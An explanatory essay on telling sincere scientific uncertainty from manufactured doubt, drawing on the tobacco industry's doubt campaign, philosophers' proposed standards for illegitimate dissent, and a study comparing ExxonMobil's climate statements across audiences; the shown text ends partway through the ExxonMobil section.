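# How to tell sincere scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt

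## What manufactured doubt is and why it resembles honest uncertainty

Regulators, journalists and ordinary citizens often have to make decisions that depend on a scientific question, such as whether a pesticide harms the people who spray it. Eventually someone tells them that the science is unsettled. Sometimes this is accurate, because study results conflict and the experts are unsure. At other times the speaker works for the firm that sells the pesticide, knows fairly well what the studies show, and wants to delay the decision for a few years. Both speakers can use the same words, and most listeners cannot check the studies themselves, so they need another way to decide how much weight to give the claim.

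Manufactured doubt is the deliberate misrepresentation of what is known, to serve an interest by making a question look more open than it is. A reporter who misreads a study and passes on the mistake is not manufacturing doubt, because the misrepresentation isn't deliberate. There also has to be something known to misrepresent. If nobody has studied a chemical, a manufacturer who says "we do not know whether it is harmful" is telling the truth, even if saying so benefits the manufacturer. The interest is usually financial, but it can also be ideological, or a government's wish to avoid blame. An organised and funded effort to spread manufactured doubt is called a doubt campaign.

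Sincere uncertainty is doubt that a speaker holds because of the evidence and would give up if the evidence changed. It is hard to recognize largely because outsiders hear what a speaker says today but have to guess what they would say if the studies had come out differently.

Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance, including deliberately. The historian of science Robert Proctor wanted a word for the subject, and in 1992 the linguist Iain Boal coined it from the Greek for "not knowing". Proctor's prime example is the tobacco industry, but the field also covers ignorance that involves no deceit about the science. For instance, knowledge of plate tectonics came at least a decade late because the military kept some of the evidence secret for reasons of undersea warfare.

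### Why uncertainty never reaches zero

The early evidence against cigarettes shows why an honest scientist can almost always say that some doubt remains. In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published interviews with patients from twenty London hospitals. Those with lung cancer were more likely to be heavy smokers than the other patients. In the same year Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham interviewed 684 people with lung cancer and found that the disease was associated with long, heavy smoking. But sick people may misremember how much they smoked, and smokers may differ from non-smokers in some other way that causes cancer. In 1953 Wynder painted tobacco tar on mice and the mice developed tumours. This made the link more biologically plausible but raised a new objection, that mouse skin may not respond to tar as human lungs do. Doll and Bradford Hill then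 followed a large group of British doctors and reported in 1954 that deaths from lung cancer rose with the amount smoked. Asking people about their habits before they fell ill dealt with the memory problem, but smokers could still have differed from non-smokers in some other way that causes cancer.

Scientific studies normally close some gaps in knowledge and leave others, so a critic who wants to name a gap will find one. The critic will usually be right that the gap exists, but it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether it matters.

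Evidence is never complete, so somebody has to set an evidential threshold, the amount of evidence that counts as enough. Where to set it depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." Suppose, with invented numbers, that banning a harmless chemical would cost a country $1 billion and leaving a harmful one on sale would cost $9 billion. If p is the probability that the chemical is harmful, the expected cost in billions is (1 − p) × 1 with a ban and p × 9 without one, so a ban is cheaper when p exceeds 1/10. If the two costs were swapped, a ban would be cheaper only when p exceeded 9/10. Two people who both put p at one half but judge the harms of a mistake differently can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

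A doubt campaign can pass for part of that disagreement. Its spokespeople typically ask for proof, which amounts to requiring certainty (p = 1), and no body of evidence reaches that. In 1976, according to ColdType (2017), the head of research at British American Tobacco conceded that the demand for scientific proof was "a formula for inaction and delay" and usually the first response of guilty parties.

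### The tobacco campaign

Most writers on manufactured doubt treat the cigarette companies' campaign as the model. Late in 1953, with the press reporting the mouse experiments and smokers worried, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called the heads of the rival firms to the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had not held such a meeting for more than a decade because they feared price-fixing charges, according to Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*. Trinity College's *Fake News* dates the meeting to 14 December and the executives' first session with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to the next day. Other accounts merge the two meetings. By 24 December, the firm's staff were calling the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations", in a memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*.

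John W. Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health about ten years earlier. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, by the historian Allan Brandt, describes how Hill and his colleagues weighed their options. They thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally or just assure the public that cigarettes were safe. Advertising would not restore confidence either, because everybody knows that advertisers have something to sell, whereas scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. So Hill had his staff look for scientists who already doubted the link, especially critics of statistical methods and people with another theory of what caused cancer. Some of these sceptics presumably meant what they said.

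On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It was intended to reach 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a tobacco archives page that reproduces the text. The companies wrote that research pointed to "many possible causes of lung cancer", that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof" that smoking was one. They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and advised by a board of outside scientists.

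An honest sceptic in January 1954 could have agreed with most of the advertisement, because much of it was true when read one sentence at a time. Lung cancer does have many possible causes, and some eminent scientists had questioned the experiments. "No proof" is correct if proof means certainty, and a careful researcher would also have asked for more studies.

One sentence differed from the rest because it described the companies' own beliefs, which readers could not test: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* brief to the Supreme Court, a trial court later found that the companies had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke by then. Knowing that smoke contains carcinogens is not quite the same as knowing that smoking gives people cancer, so the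 case for calling the companies insincere is weaker for 1954 than for later years. But they kept to the same "open question" position for more than forty years, while privately understanding the harm better than public health authorities did.

The research committee was also less independent than readers of the advertisement would have thought, because Hill & Knowlton ran it, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The companies also set up the Tobacco Institute, a publicity body that denied any link between smoking and disease, and paid more than $600 million over the years to fund it.

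### How the documents came out

For four decades outsiders could see little beyond the tobacco companies' public statements. Then in 1994 an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages from the files of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and one set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz gave it to the UCSF Library, and the company sued the library unsuccessfully to have the papers removed. Far larger releases came from lawsuits in which US states tried to recover the cost of treating smokers. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to place millions of documents in public depositories and publish them online, and the library began its own archive with about 40 million pages.

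The most quoted document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for using advertisements to answer the industry's critics. Its unnamed author wrote that "Doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives a fuller extract, in which the author adds that once a controversy existed, there would be a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The author may well have thought that the facts favoured cigarettes. On its own, the memo is good evidence that people at the company wanted a controversy, but much weaker evidence that they knew the industry's critics were right.

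Other tobacco industry documents are harder to interpret as innocent. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had followed a single strategy for nearly twenty years. He described it as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a passage that SourceWatch takes from the court record. He counted the industry's encouragement of scientific research as part of the strategy. British American Tobacco staff described the aim of an international industry committee as "throwing up a smoke screen".

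In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired to defraud smokers, and she traced the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel (CNNMoney, 2006). An appeals court upheld the core of the ruling in 2009, writing that it was not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". The judges added that while sowing doubt in public, the companies "internally acknowledged as fact that smoking causes disease" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2009). The U.S. Department of Justice's brief is not a neutral summary of the case, because the department was the companies' opponent. But it quotes the courts at length, and the companies' lawyer told the appeals judges that the companies had not challenged any finding of fact.

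Evidence of this quality is rare, and it came too late for most of the people who needed it. A smoker in 1954 had only the advertisement and the newspapers to go on, and anyone judging a current dispute is in much the same position.

Tobacco was probably not the first industry to work this way. American sugar companies set up a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position, eleven years before the tobacco committee started work, and in 1954 the committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, which describes the hire| 

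in detail, presents it as a chance for the tobacco side to learn sugar's methods. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further and credits sugar with inventing many of them. Hockett's move shows one route by which the methods could have travelled, though not how much of the later campaign came from it. Nor did the approach stop with tobacco. In 2002 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised clients, in a memo quoted in Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty*, that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think the science was settled.

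### Makers and repeaters, claims and sources

Most people who spread manufactured doubt did not create it. It is created by people who distort the evidence on purpose and by the publicists and researchers who knowingly help them. Others then repeat it, often in good faith. For example, the tobacco industry persuaded journalists that responsible reporters had a duty to cover the "debate", according to a passage in LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt*. Similarly, the Marshall Institute, an American think tank, once gave the federal government a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures and included only the data that fitted that explanation. Members of the cabinet praised the report, and an official who later repeated its argument may have believed it.

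If a campaign to manufacture doubt succeeds, far more people will repeat the doubt than created it. Someone who voices it at a dinner table or in a newspaper column is therefore probably sincere, though they may still be wrong. Calling them a liar is unfair and doesn't address the source of the doubt. It is more useful to ask where the doubt started and who kept it going.

Judging a claim is also different from judging its source. A company can say something true for bad reasons, as the tobacco companies did when they wrote that lung cancer has many possible causes, and an honest scientist can be mistaken. Evidence of bad faith is a reason to disregard the speaker's testimony, but it does not show that the opposite claim is true. If someone would call the science unsettled whatever the studies found, their saying so gives listeners no information. Listeners still have to look at the studies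 or find someone trustworthy who has.

### The two errors

Someone judging doubt can be fooled by a campaign, which causes delay. With cigarettes, the delay lasted decades. The opposite mistake is to silence an honest dissenter, someone who sincerely objects to a scientific conclusion that most colleagues accept. That mistake could also have done harm in the history of smoking. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* notes that the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer in 1939, when people commonly blamed the rise in lung cancer on cars, roads and factories. If everyone had followed a rule of ignoring dissent, the public would have been protected from the later Frank Statement, but the surgeons' warning would have been ignored too.

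A regulator who dismisses every industry-funded doubt will miss some good criticism, while one who hears out every objection can be delayed indefinitely. Reducing one of these errors generally increases the other. The main way to reduce both at once is to get better evidence about the speaker.

Five checks supply some of that evidence, mostly without access to private files. An outsider can compare what the speaker tells different audiences, watch whether the speaker's claims change as evidence arrives, and trace the funding and interests behind those claims. An outsider can also ask whether the speaker proposes any way to settle the question, and look for misleading tactics. One published catalogue lists 28 such tactics.

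## What makes a doubt illegitimate: the standards philosophers have proposed

Each of these checks relies on an indicator, an observable feature that is more common in manufactured doubt than in sincere doubt, or the reverse. Before using them, a judge needs some idea of what makes a doubt illegitimate, and philosophers of science disagree about that.

Most philosophers who have proposed standards want to separate dissent that helps science, even when it turns out to be mistaken, from dissent that holds science back. This isn't quite the same as separating sincere doubt from manufactured doubt, because a sincere crank can waste years of other people's time and a company's hired critic can find a real mistake. Some of the standards concern the dissenter's motives, while others concern the quality of the research or who gets hurt if the dissenter is wrong.

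### Bad faith and conflicts of interest

The most obvious standard is that doubt is illegitimate when the doubter doesn't mean it. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes defended a version of this in her 2019 book *Why Trust Science?*. According to Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, she considers dissent inappropriate if the dissenting scientists act in bad faith and also have a conflict of interest because they or their industry sponsors could lose money if people accepted the consensus. The tobacco companies fit this description well.

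Biddle and Leuschner (2015) discuss a less clear case in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*. By their account, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who produced results contradicting the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They think something was wrong with the offer, but they reject two common explanations of what it was.

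One explanation is that the institute would pay for only one result. But scientists often set out to get a particular result. A researcher who works within an established theory expects an experiment to come out a certain way, and if it doesn't, suspects a mistake in the experiment before suspecting the theory. The other explanation is that the institute had a political and economic agenda. But scientists also want money and fame, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher has argued that such motives can be useful. For instance, the wish to be first can lead researchers to spread out over several approaches when they might otherwise all choose the same one.

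That leaves people who care only about politics or money. If nobody involved wants the truth, little stops them from choosing methods that give the desired answer. Biddle and Leuschner accept that such dissent probably does harm, but they don't adopt lack of interest in the truth as their standard. Some climate sceptics believe what they say, and an outsider can rarely show that a scientist has no interest in the truth.

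In *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (2023), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objects that motives don't determine what research is worth. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American sugar industry sponsored research that blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease, diverting attention from sugar. She regards the findings about fat as arguably sound, whatever the sponsors wanted (some historians dispute the story of a sugar conspiracy). If a researcher fabricates data to mislead people, the research is bad because the data are fabricated, not because of the motive. She adds that it is often unclear whose motives count, because many people work on a study and others then use the results for their own purposes. People also hide bad motives, and proof of them usually arrives late, as it did with tobacco.

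These are good reasons not to judge research by the motives behind it. But a speaker's bad faith still matters for listeners who can't evaluate a study themselves and have to decide whether to take the speaker's word.

The conflict-of-interest half of Oreskes's standard has another problem. She accepts that industry-funded science can be valuable if the scientists disclose their conflicts and their colleagues examine the work critically. Miller replies that legitimacy then depends on whether the dissenters respect the norms of critical scrutiny, and the philosopher Helen Longino had already proposed a standard of that kind.

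### Refusing to take up criticism

Longino argues that science gets its objectivity from the way scientists criticise one another. De Melo-Martín (2024), in *Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction*, lists the conditions that Longino thinks a scientific community needs. It must have places to publish criticism, some shared standards, and equality of intellectual authority. Its members must also respond to criticism, which Longino calls "uptake". She wants communities to cultivate dissent, but dissenters must respond to criticism too. Miller reads her as saying that dissent becomes inappropriate when dissenters ignore their critics and carry on.

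A judge can apply this standard from the public record, without guessing at anyone's motives, but it is hard to decide what counts as taking up criticism. De Melo-Martín and her colleague Kristen Intemann have argued since 2014 that norms like these can't separate good dissent from bad. De Melo-Martín writes that some reasonable interpretations of the norms would condemn valuable research, while others would allow cases that many people consider typical of bad dissent, such as attacks on climate science.

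If uptake only means replying to critics, a well-funded campaign can easily meet the standard, because it can afford to keep publishing replies. If uptake means giving up an objection once most experts have rejected it, honest dissenters who are right will often fail the standard. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were in a small minority when they first argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, but the consensus later shifted to their view.

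A dispute over past temperatures shows how hard the standard is to apply. In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of reconstructed temperatures over several centuries, which became known as the "hockey stick" because of its steep rise at the end. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed in 2003 that the graph depended on bad data. Critics found that they had used an incorrect version of the data set. In 2005 the pair made a new argument, that the graph's shape came from a statistical choice. One could say that they dropped a failed objection and moved on to another, as scientists should, or that they kept their conclusion and looked for a new reason to believe it.

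The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson has defended Longino by distinguishing the certainty people need before they act from the certainty they need before they claim to know something. If regulators could act before the science was settled, companies would have less reason to run doubt campaigns. But as Miller points out, scientists would still need to know when they may stop answering objections.

Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, raises a different objection. If communities must cultivate dissent, they would seem to be obliged to cultivate racist scientists too, such as Nazi race scientists. Longino's defenders usually answer that such people don't respond to criticism. Hicks thinks this is the wrong reason to exclude them, because their moral views are reason enough.

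### Broken standards and risks to other people

Biddle and Leuschner judge dissent by its effects, which avoids the question of motive. They call it "epistemically detrimental" if it impedes the production of knowledge. They think it can do this by making scientists spend their time on pointless objections, or by making them afraid to study a subject or state their conclusions firmly.

Mann's experience is Biddle and Leuschner's main example of wasted time. In June 2005, after a newspaper article about McIntyre's criticisms, the congressman Joe Barton sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, his computer code and a history of his research. Mann later wrote that dealing with the demands took a great deal of time and required legal advice. Mann was a party to the dispute, and Biddle and Leuschner draw heavily on his book. But a review by the US National Academy of Sciences supported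 his team's work, though with less confidence in the temperatures before 1600. The evidence that scientists have become afraid is weaker. Several studies found that IPCC reports had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise. Fear of being called alarmist is one possible explanation, which Biddle and Leuschner say needs further investigation.

Their standard builds on inductive risk and asks who would pay for each mistake. If people wrongly accept the hypothesis that a chemical is harmful, the main losers are the companies that make it, and Biddle and Leuschner call this a producer risk. If people wrongly reject the hypothesis, the main losers are those exposed to the chemical, and that is a public risk. Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental, they propose, if all four of these conditions hold:

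1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The research behind the objection violates established conventional standards.
3. That research guards against producer risks by letting public risks grow.
4. Those who bear the producer risks are mostly not those who bear the public risks.

Miller applies the conditions to smoking. People who wrongly rejected the link with cancer risked illness and death for themselves and those around them. The contrarian research used dubious standards, and it protected the tobacco companies' profits while it harmed public health. Most of the harm from the mistake fell on the public and little of it on the companies.

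Biddle and Leuschner include the condition about standards because every experimenter has to trade false alarms against missed harms, and a company could otherwise say that it simply prefers a different balance. They take their answer from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. Scientists agree on conventions about acceptable error so that they can tell how far to trust a result without knowing who produced it. A researcher who quietly breaks a convention to get a preferred result takes advantage of that trust.

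Wilholt's example is bisphenol A, a chemical that acts like the hormone oestrogen. In one review, 90% of the government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. De Melo-Martín adds that some of those studies included a group of rats that received DES, a well-known oestrogenic drug. Even those rats showed no effect, so the researchers should have realised that they were using the wrong animal, but they didn't mention this group in their publications. Experts advising the US National Toxicology Program have written that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

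Biddle and Leuschner use an example from physics to explain why the severity of the consequences affects whether dissent holds back knowledge. Suppose someone used shoddy research to attack Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. That would be bad science, but physicists could ignore it, because no industry would lose money over the answer and no politician would summon them to defend their work. For the same reason, the four conditions are meant for societies like the present ones, in which think tanks and companies spread research that suits them. In a society organised differently, dissent could meet all four and do little damage. Biddle and Leuschner object to the $10,000 offer on similar grounds. They see nothing wrong with such an offer in principle, but under present conditions it was likely to attract skewed research that others would use to attack climate scientists.

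De Melo-Martín and Intemann give two counterexamples, the denial that HIV causes AIDS and doubts about the safety of childhood vaccines. Miller agrees that both are clear cases of bad dissent. But drug companies sell the vaccines and the AIDS treatments, so this dissent goes against the producers' interests and doesn't meet the conditions about producer risks. Even climate change denial fits the conditions less neatly than it seems to. It helps fossil fuel companies but hurts alternative energy companies, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC from 2002 to 2015, was the director of one. Biddle and Leuschner only claimed that their four conditions are enough to make dissent detrimental, so bad dissent that doesn't meet them does not strictly refute the account. But someone who relied on the conditions alone would overlook some very harmful dissent.

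De Melo-Martín and Intemann also object that the two sides of a dispute may accept the same rule but disagree about who has broken it. Biddle and Leuschner accuse McIntyre and McKitrick of discarding a real pattern in the data as if it were noise, but the two sides were arguing about whether the pattern was real. Miller thinks this objection misreads Wilholt, whose standards are limits on how often researchers may be wrong. This reply is fair where a community has set a numerical limit in advance, but many choices of method have no such limit.

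### Skewed research that reaches the public

In *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, Le Bihan and Amadi (2017) argue that hidden agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for detrimental dissent. In their view, skewed science combined with effective dissemination to the public consistently produces it. Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, explains that they are distinguishing factors that cause detrimental dissent under a very wide range of conditions from factors that contribute only in particular circumstances. A financial interest would belong to the second group, because it can lead someone to rig a study or pay to publicise one, but many people with financial interests do neither.

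Amadi (2017) adds, in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, that interests and values are unavoidable in climate science and in any other research that bears on policy, so finding them does little to show whether a particular piece of dissent is bad.

This proposal is easier to apply to HIV and vaccines, because nobody has to work out which companies gain. But anyone applying it still has to decide whether the research is skewed, which raises the same arguments about who broke which rule. Dissemination is hard to use as a warning, because by the time it has clearly been effective, the public is already confused. Good dissenters also seek publicity. De Melo-Martín mentions groups that scientists don't recognise as experts, who may have to go to the public to get scientists to listen. Le Bihan and Amadi can answer that publicity is only a problem when the science is skewed,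 but then the test depends mostly on the judgement about skew. They also seem to leave out campaigns that use accurate research to draw attention away from a harm.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller wants to keep the reasoning behind Biddle and Leuschner's account but drop its focus on producers, because what producers make is sometimes the problem and sometimes the solution. He proposes three conditions and considers dissent inappropriate if it fails any of them.

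The easiest condition to apply concerns evidential thresholds. Dissenters must set a standard of evidence that lets researchers learn something, and they must not knowingly make an unwelcome result unlikely. By convention, scientists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Miller thinks 4.6% or 6% would have worked equally well. A threshold of 45% would not, because nearly half of all tests on harmless chemicals would then raise a false alarm. Values can properly decide the exact figure within the workable range. If missing a poison would be worse than a false alarm, regulators might accept 7%, or presume a substance unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

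Miller's example of a violation is an experiment from 2001. An industry researcher fed ladybirds corn genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms, and after eight days nearly all of them were dead. In the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybirds. This comes close to manufactured doubt as defined here. The earlier experiment gave the researcher good reason to expect deaths on the eighth day, and a judge can see this without knowing what the researcher was thinking.

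The other two conditions are political legitimacy and fairness. The dissent must come from a legitimate process, and so must any government decision based on it. Miller suggests that this would rule out massive lobbying and require adequate representation of the public and the people affected. Fairness means that accepting the dissenting view would distribute the risks of error justly among different groups. Powerless people, for example, should not have to bear the consequences of other people's mistakes.

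Miller deliberately leaves open which processes are legitimate and which distributions are just, because ideas of legitimacy vary between political cultures and he regards justice as a question for ethicists and ordinary politics. That is reasonable, but it makes these conditions less useful for judging dissent, since a libertarian and a socialist could agree on every fact about a dispute and still disagree about whether the dissent is fair.

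A claim can also be true even if it imposes unfair risks. Miller replies that value judgements enter research at many points, so flawed values lead to flawed claims about the world. This is convincing when the values have influenced the method, as they arguably did in the choice of rats for the bisphenol A studies, but less so when the research is sound and only its consequences are unfair. Miller considers an invented case of the latter, in which a villain threatens to destroy the northern hemisphere if anyone accepts that bacteria cause disease. He answers that the danger comes from the villain, not the theory, and that a realistic case would be hard to find.

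### When knowledge best explains a consensus

The fairness condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. Most doctors believe that HIV causes AIDS and that patients suffer without treatment. The deniers believe that the treatments cause the symptoms. Each side can therefore accuse the other of exposing patients to an unfair risk. Thabo Mbeki based public health policy on the deniers' view when he was president of South Africa.

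Miller's solution is to adopt the predictions of whichever side is more likely to have knowledge. To find out, he asks why the experts agree. Experts sometimes agree because agreement serves some purpose that has nothing to do with truth. They may also have been lucky, or have a shared bias, or have all been deceived. If a judge can rule out these explanations, the best one left is that the experts know what they are talking about. Miller looks for three signs of this:

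- Shared meanings. The researchers use the same terms in the same way and start from the same basic assumptions, so they are not just appearing to agree.
- Varied evidence. The support seems to come from several different techniques and methods. A fault in one of them would not account for all of it.
- Social diversity. The people who agree include men and women, liberals and conservatives, and researchers from both the public and private sectors, which makes a common interest or ideology a less likely explanation.

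The judge then asks the same question about the dissenters. If money or personal investment in a theory explains their position better than the evidence does, their dissent doesn't count against the consensus.

Miller concludes that the consensus on HIV passes his test. He thinks the best explanation of the dissent is the personal investment of a few scientists, mainly the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, and the political support they obtained. On that basis, denying patients treatment exposes them to unfair risk. Miller says he had no space to present the evidence for this explanation, so readers have to take that half of the argument on trust. The explanation also makes the argument depend on motives again, which are hard to establish. However, personal investment isn't the same as bad faith, since people who have built a career on a theory often sincerely believe it. A health minister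 could use Miller's test to decide against relying on Duesberg without finding out whether Duesberg was sincere.

A test like this doesn't have to favour the majority. Miller discusses Copernicus, who was in a minority and was right that the planets go round the sun. But Copernicus was wrong about much else, and he couldn't explain why the earth seems to stand still or why astronomers saw no parallax, the apparent shift in the positions of the stars that a moving earth should cause. Miller calls his view a correct speculation that fell short of knowledge. The other side didn't have knowledge either, because the Church had kept people from exploring alternatives. Someone applying the test at the time would have left the question open, which seems about right.

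A consensus that companies have helped to create is a harder case. De Melo-Martín gives the example of opioid painkillers. In 1996 the American Pain Society proposed treating pain as a "fifth vital sign", in response to reasonable concerns that doctors were undertreating it. Other medical societies supported the idea, as did the Veterans Affairs health system and the Joint Commission, a regulatory body. Meanwhile drug companies marketed opioids aggressively, paid for publications and talks by physicians, and influenced the guidelines that doctors followed. The resulting consensus understated the risk of addiction. Because both public and private organisations shared it, someone who checked only who agreed might well have thought it socially diverse. To catch the problem, they would also have had to ask who had paid for the evidence.

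### Whether the objections defeat indicators

Someone deciding whether to take a speaker's word should still look for bad faith. The other standards describe research, procedures or consequences, and a sincere person can fall short of any of them. They are useful because they identify visible effects that bad faith tends to have, such as an experiment that stops a day early.

De Melo-Martín argues that a criterion for spotting research that produces ignorance must be reliable and must work early enough to prevent the harm. In her view, none of the proposed criteria meets both requirements. She also gives innocent explanations for some features that outsiders might treat as signs of bad faith. Scientists with financial interests can do valid research, people sometimes have good reasons to address the public before the experts, and a critic can be right about a flaw in a theory without having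 a better one.

These examples refute any rule that everyone who shows a certain feature is acting in bad faith, but the feature may still be more common among dishonest speakers than honest ones. If conflicts of interest are more common among people who manufacture doubt, learning of one should make someone assessing a doubt somewhat more suspicious, even though many honest scientists have conflicts too. How much more suspicious depends on how common conflicts are in each group, which has to be determined from data.

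Philosophers have had a similar argument about how to define science. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific if some observation could disprove it. But some astrological claims are easy to test, such as the claim that Mars makes people violent, while no single experiment would persuade physicists to give up the conservation of energy. Resnik and Elliott (2023) recount in *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem* that many philosophers stopped looking for a strict definition and instead listed criteria that a theory can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They recommend the same approach to the influence of values on research, and compare it to sanitation ratings, in which an A means that a business meets every standard and a B means that it meets fewer. They are grading research, not honesty, but honesty is at least as hard to define strictly.

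De Melo-Martín accepts that how reliable a criterion must be depends on how people use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 dissenting papers come from a doubt campaign, and that an indicator flags 8 of those 10 along with 18 of the 90 honest papers. Only 8 of the 26 flagged papers, or 31%, are then manufactured. A journal that rejected every flagged paper would suppress 18 honest papers to stop 8 manufactured ones. If reviewers just read the flagged papers more carefully, the honest authors would lose little, and the reviewers would be focusing on a group in which manufactured papers are about three times as common as in the whole set. De Melo-Martín thinks extra scrutiny does little harm, because scientists are supposed to examine all research carefully anyway. She objects much more strongly to banning or ignoring research on the basis of unreliable criteria, partly because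 scientific communities can be hostile to outsiders who question their assumptions.

So her argument about reliability defeats strict criteria and the use of weak ones to silence people, but not indicators that only adjust how much a listener trusts a speaker. Her demand that a criterion work early enough is harder to answer, because a weak clue that turns up thirty years late is as little use as a strong one. That demand gives people judging a doubt a reason to prefer indicators they can observe during the dispute, such as public statements and disclosed funding, over those that depend on a leak or a lawsuit. She also doubts that identifying bad research does much to prevent harm, but that objection concerns what people do with a judgement after they have reached it.

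Elliott thinks that criteria like Miller's work well in egregious cases but much less well in others, such as the dispute over bisphenol A and similar chemicals. Some commentators think that industry influence has led the dissenters in that dispute to ignore compelling evidence of harm, while others think the situation is more complicated and the dissenters deserve a hearing. If the indicators in such a case conflict, the judge should report that the speaker's sincerity is uncertain.

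## Comparing what an actor tells different audiences

Someone who doubts a conclusion because of the evidence has the same reason to doubt it in a laboratory, a boardroom or a newspaper. A company that manufactures doubt is in a different position. It wants the public to be unsure, but its managers need accurate advice and its scientists have to get past the referees of academic journals. Its statements are therefore more likely to vary with the audience. A judge can look for this in five steps:

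1. Choose one proposition, such as "people are warming the climate". A company can accept this and still sincerely doubt that a particular treaty would help, so a judge who mixes the two questions will find contradictions that aren't there.
2. Collect the actor's statements and sort them by audience.
3. Code each statement as acknowledging the proposition, doubting it, doing both, or taking no position.
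4. Set aside any doubts that were reasonable at the time.
5. Among the statements that take a position, compare the share that acknowledge the proposition in front of each audience.

### The ExxonMobil documents

In 2015 journalists published internal documents in which scientists at the oil company Exxon discussed global warming. ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with its competitor Mobil in 1999, accused its critics of cherry-picking and challenged people to read the documents and make up their own minds. Naomi Oreskes, the historian who proposed the bad-faith standard for dissent, and her Harvard colleague Geoffrey Supran took up the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017).

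Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes sorted 187 ExxonMobil documents on climate change into four groups: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as conference papers and speeches, and 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces. The advertorials ran in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004 and could have reached millions of readers. Half of the peer-reviewed publications had been cited no more than about 21 times, from which Supran and Oreskes infer that a typical one had tens to hundreds of readers.

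The coding started with individual passages. A passage counted as acknowledging human-caused warming if it said so outright, with or without figures. It also counted if it only implied this, for example by taking for granted that emissions cause warming or by referring to a scientific consensus. A passage counted as doubt if it treated the warming itself, or the human contribution to it, as uncertain. The authors then gave each document one of five labels:

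- "Acknowledge", if it contained acknowledgement and no doubt.
- "Doubt", if it contained doubt and no acknowledgement.
- "Acknowledge and Doubt", if it contained both.
- "Reasonable Doubt", if it contained only doubts that were reasonable at its date.
- "No Position", if it didn't address the question.

One of the authors coded every document. As a check, both of them independently coded a random sample of 36 and chose the same label for 89%. Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so the authors also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and about 0 when they guess. The authors scored 0.85, and researchers usually regard anything above 0.8 as reliable. But a high alpha only shows that two people read the documents in the same way, and they could still share a bias.

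The results for human-caused warming were:

| Kind of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. The gap between the advertorials and the other documents remains when documents without a position are included. Of all the peer-reviewed publications, 54% acknowledged human-caused warming, as did 50% of the internal documents and 8% of the advertorials.

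The wording differed between audiences as much as the numbers did. According to an internal Exxon study from 1979, "the most widely held theory" was that burning fossil fuels was adding carbon dioxide to the air and that this would warm the earth's surface. In 1997 Mobil told newspaper readers, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

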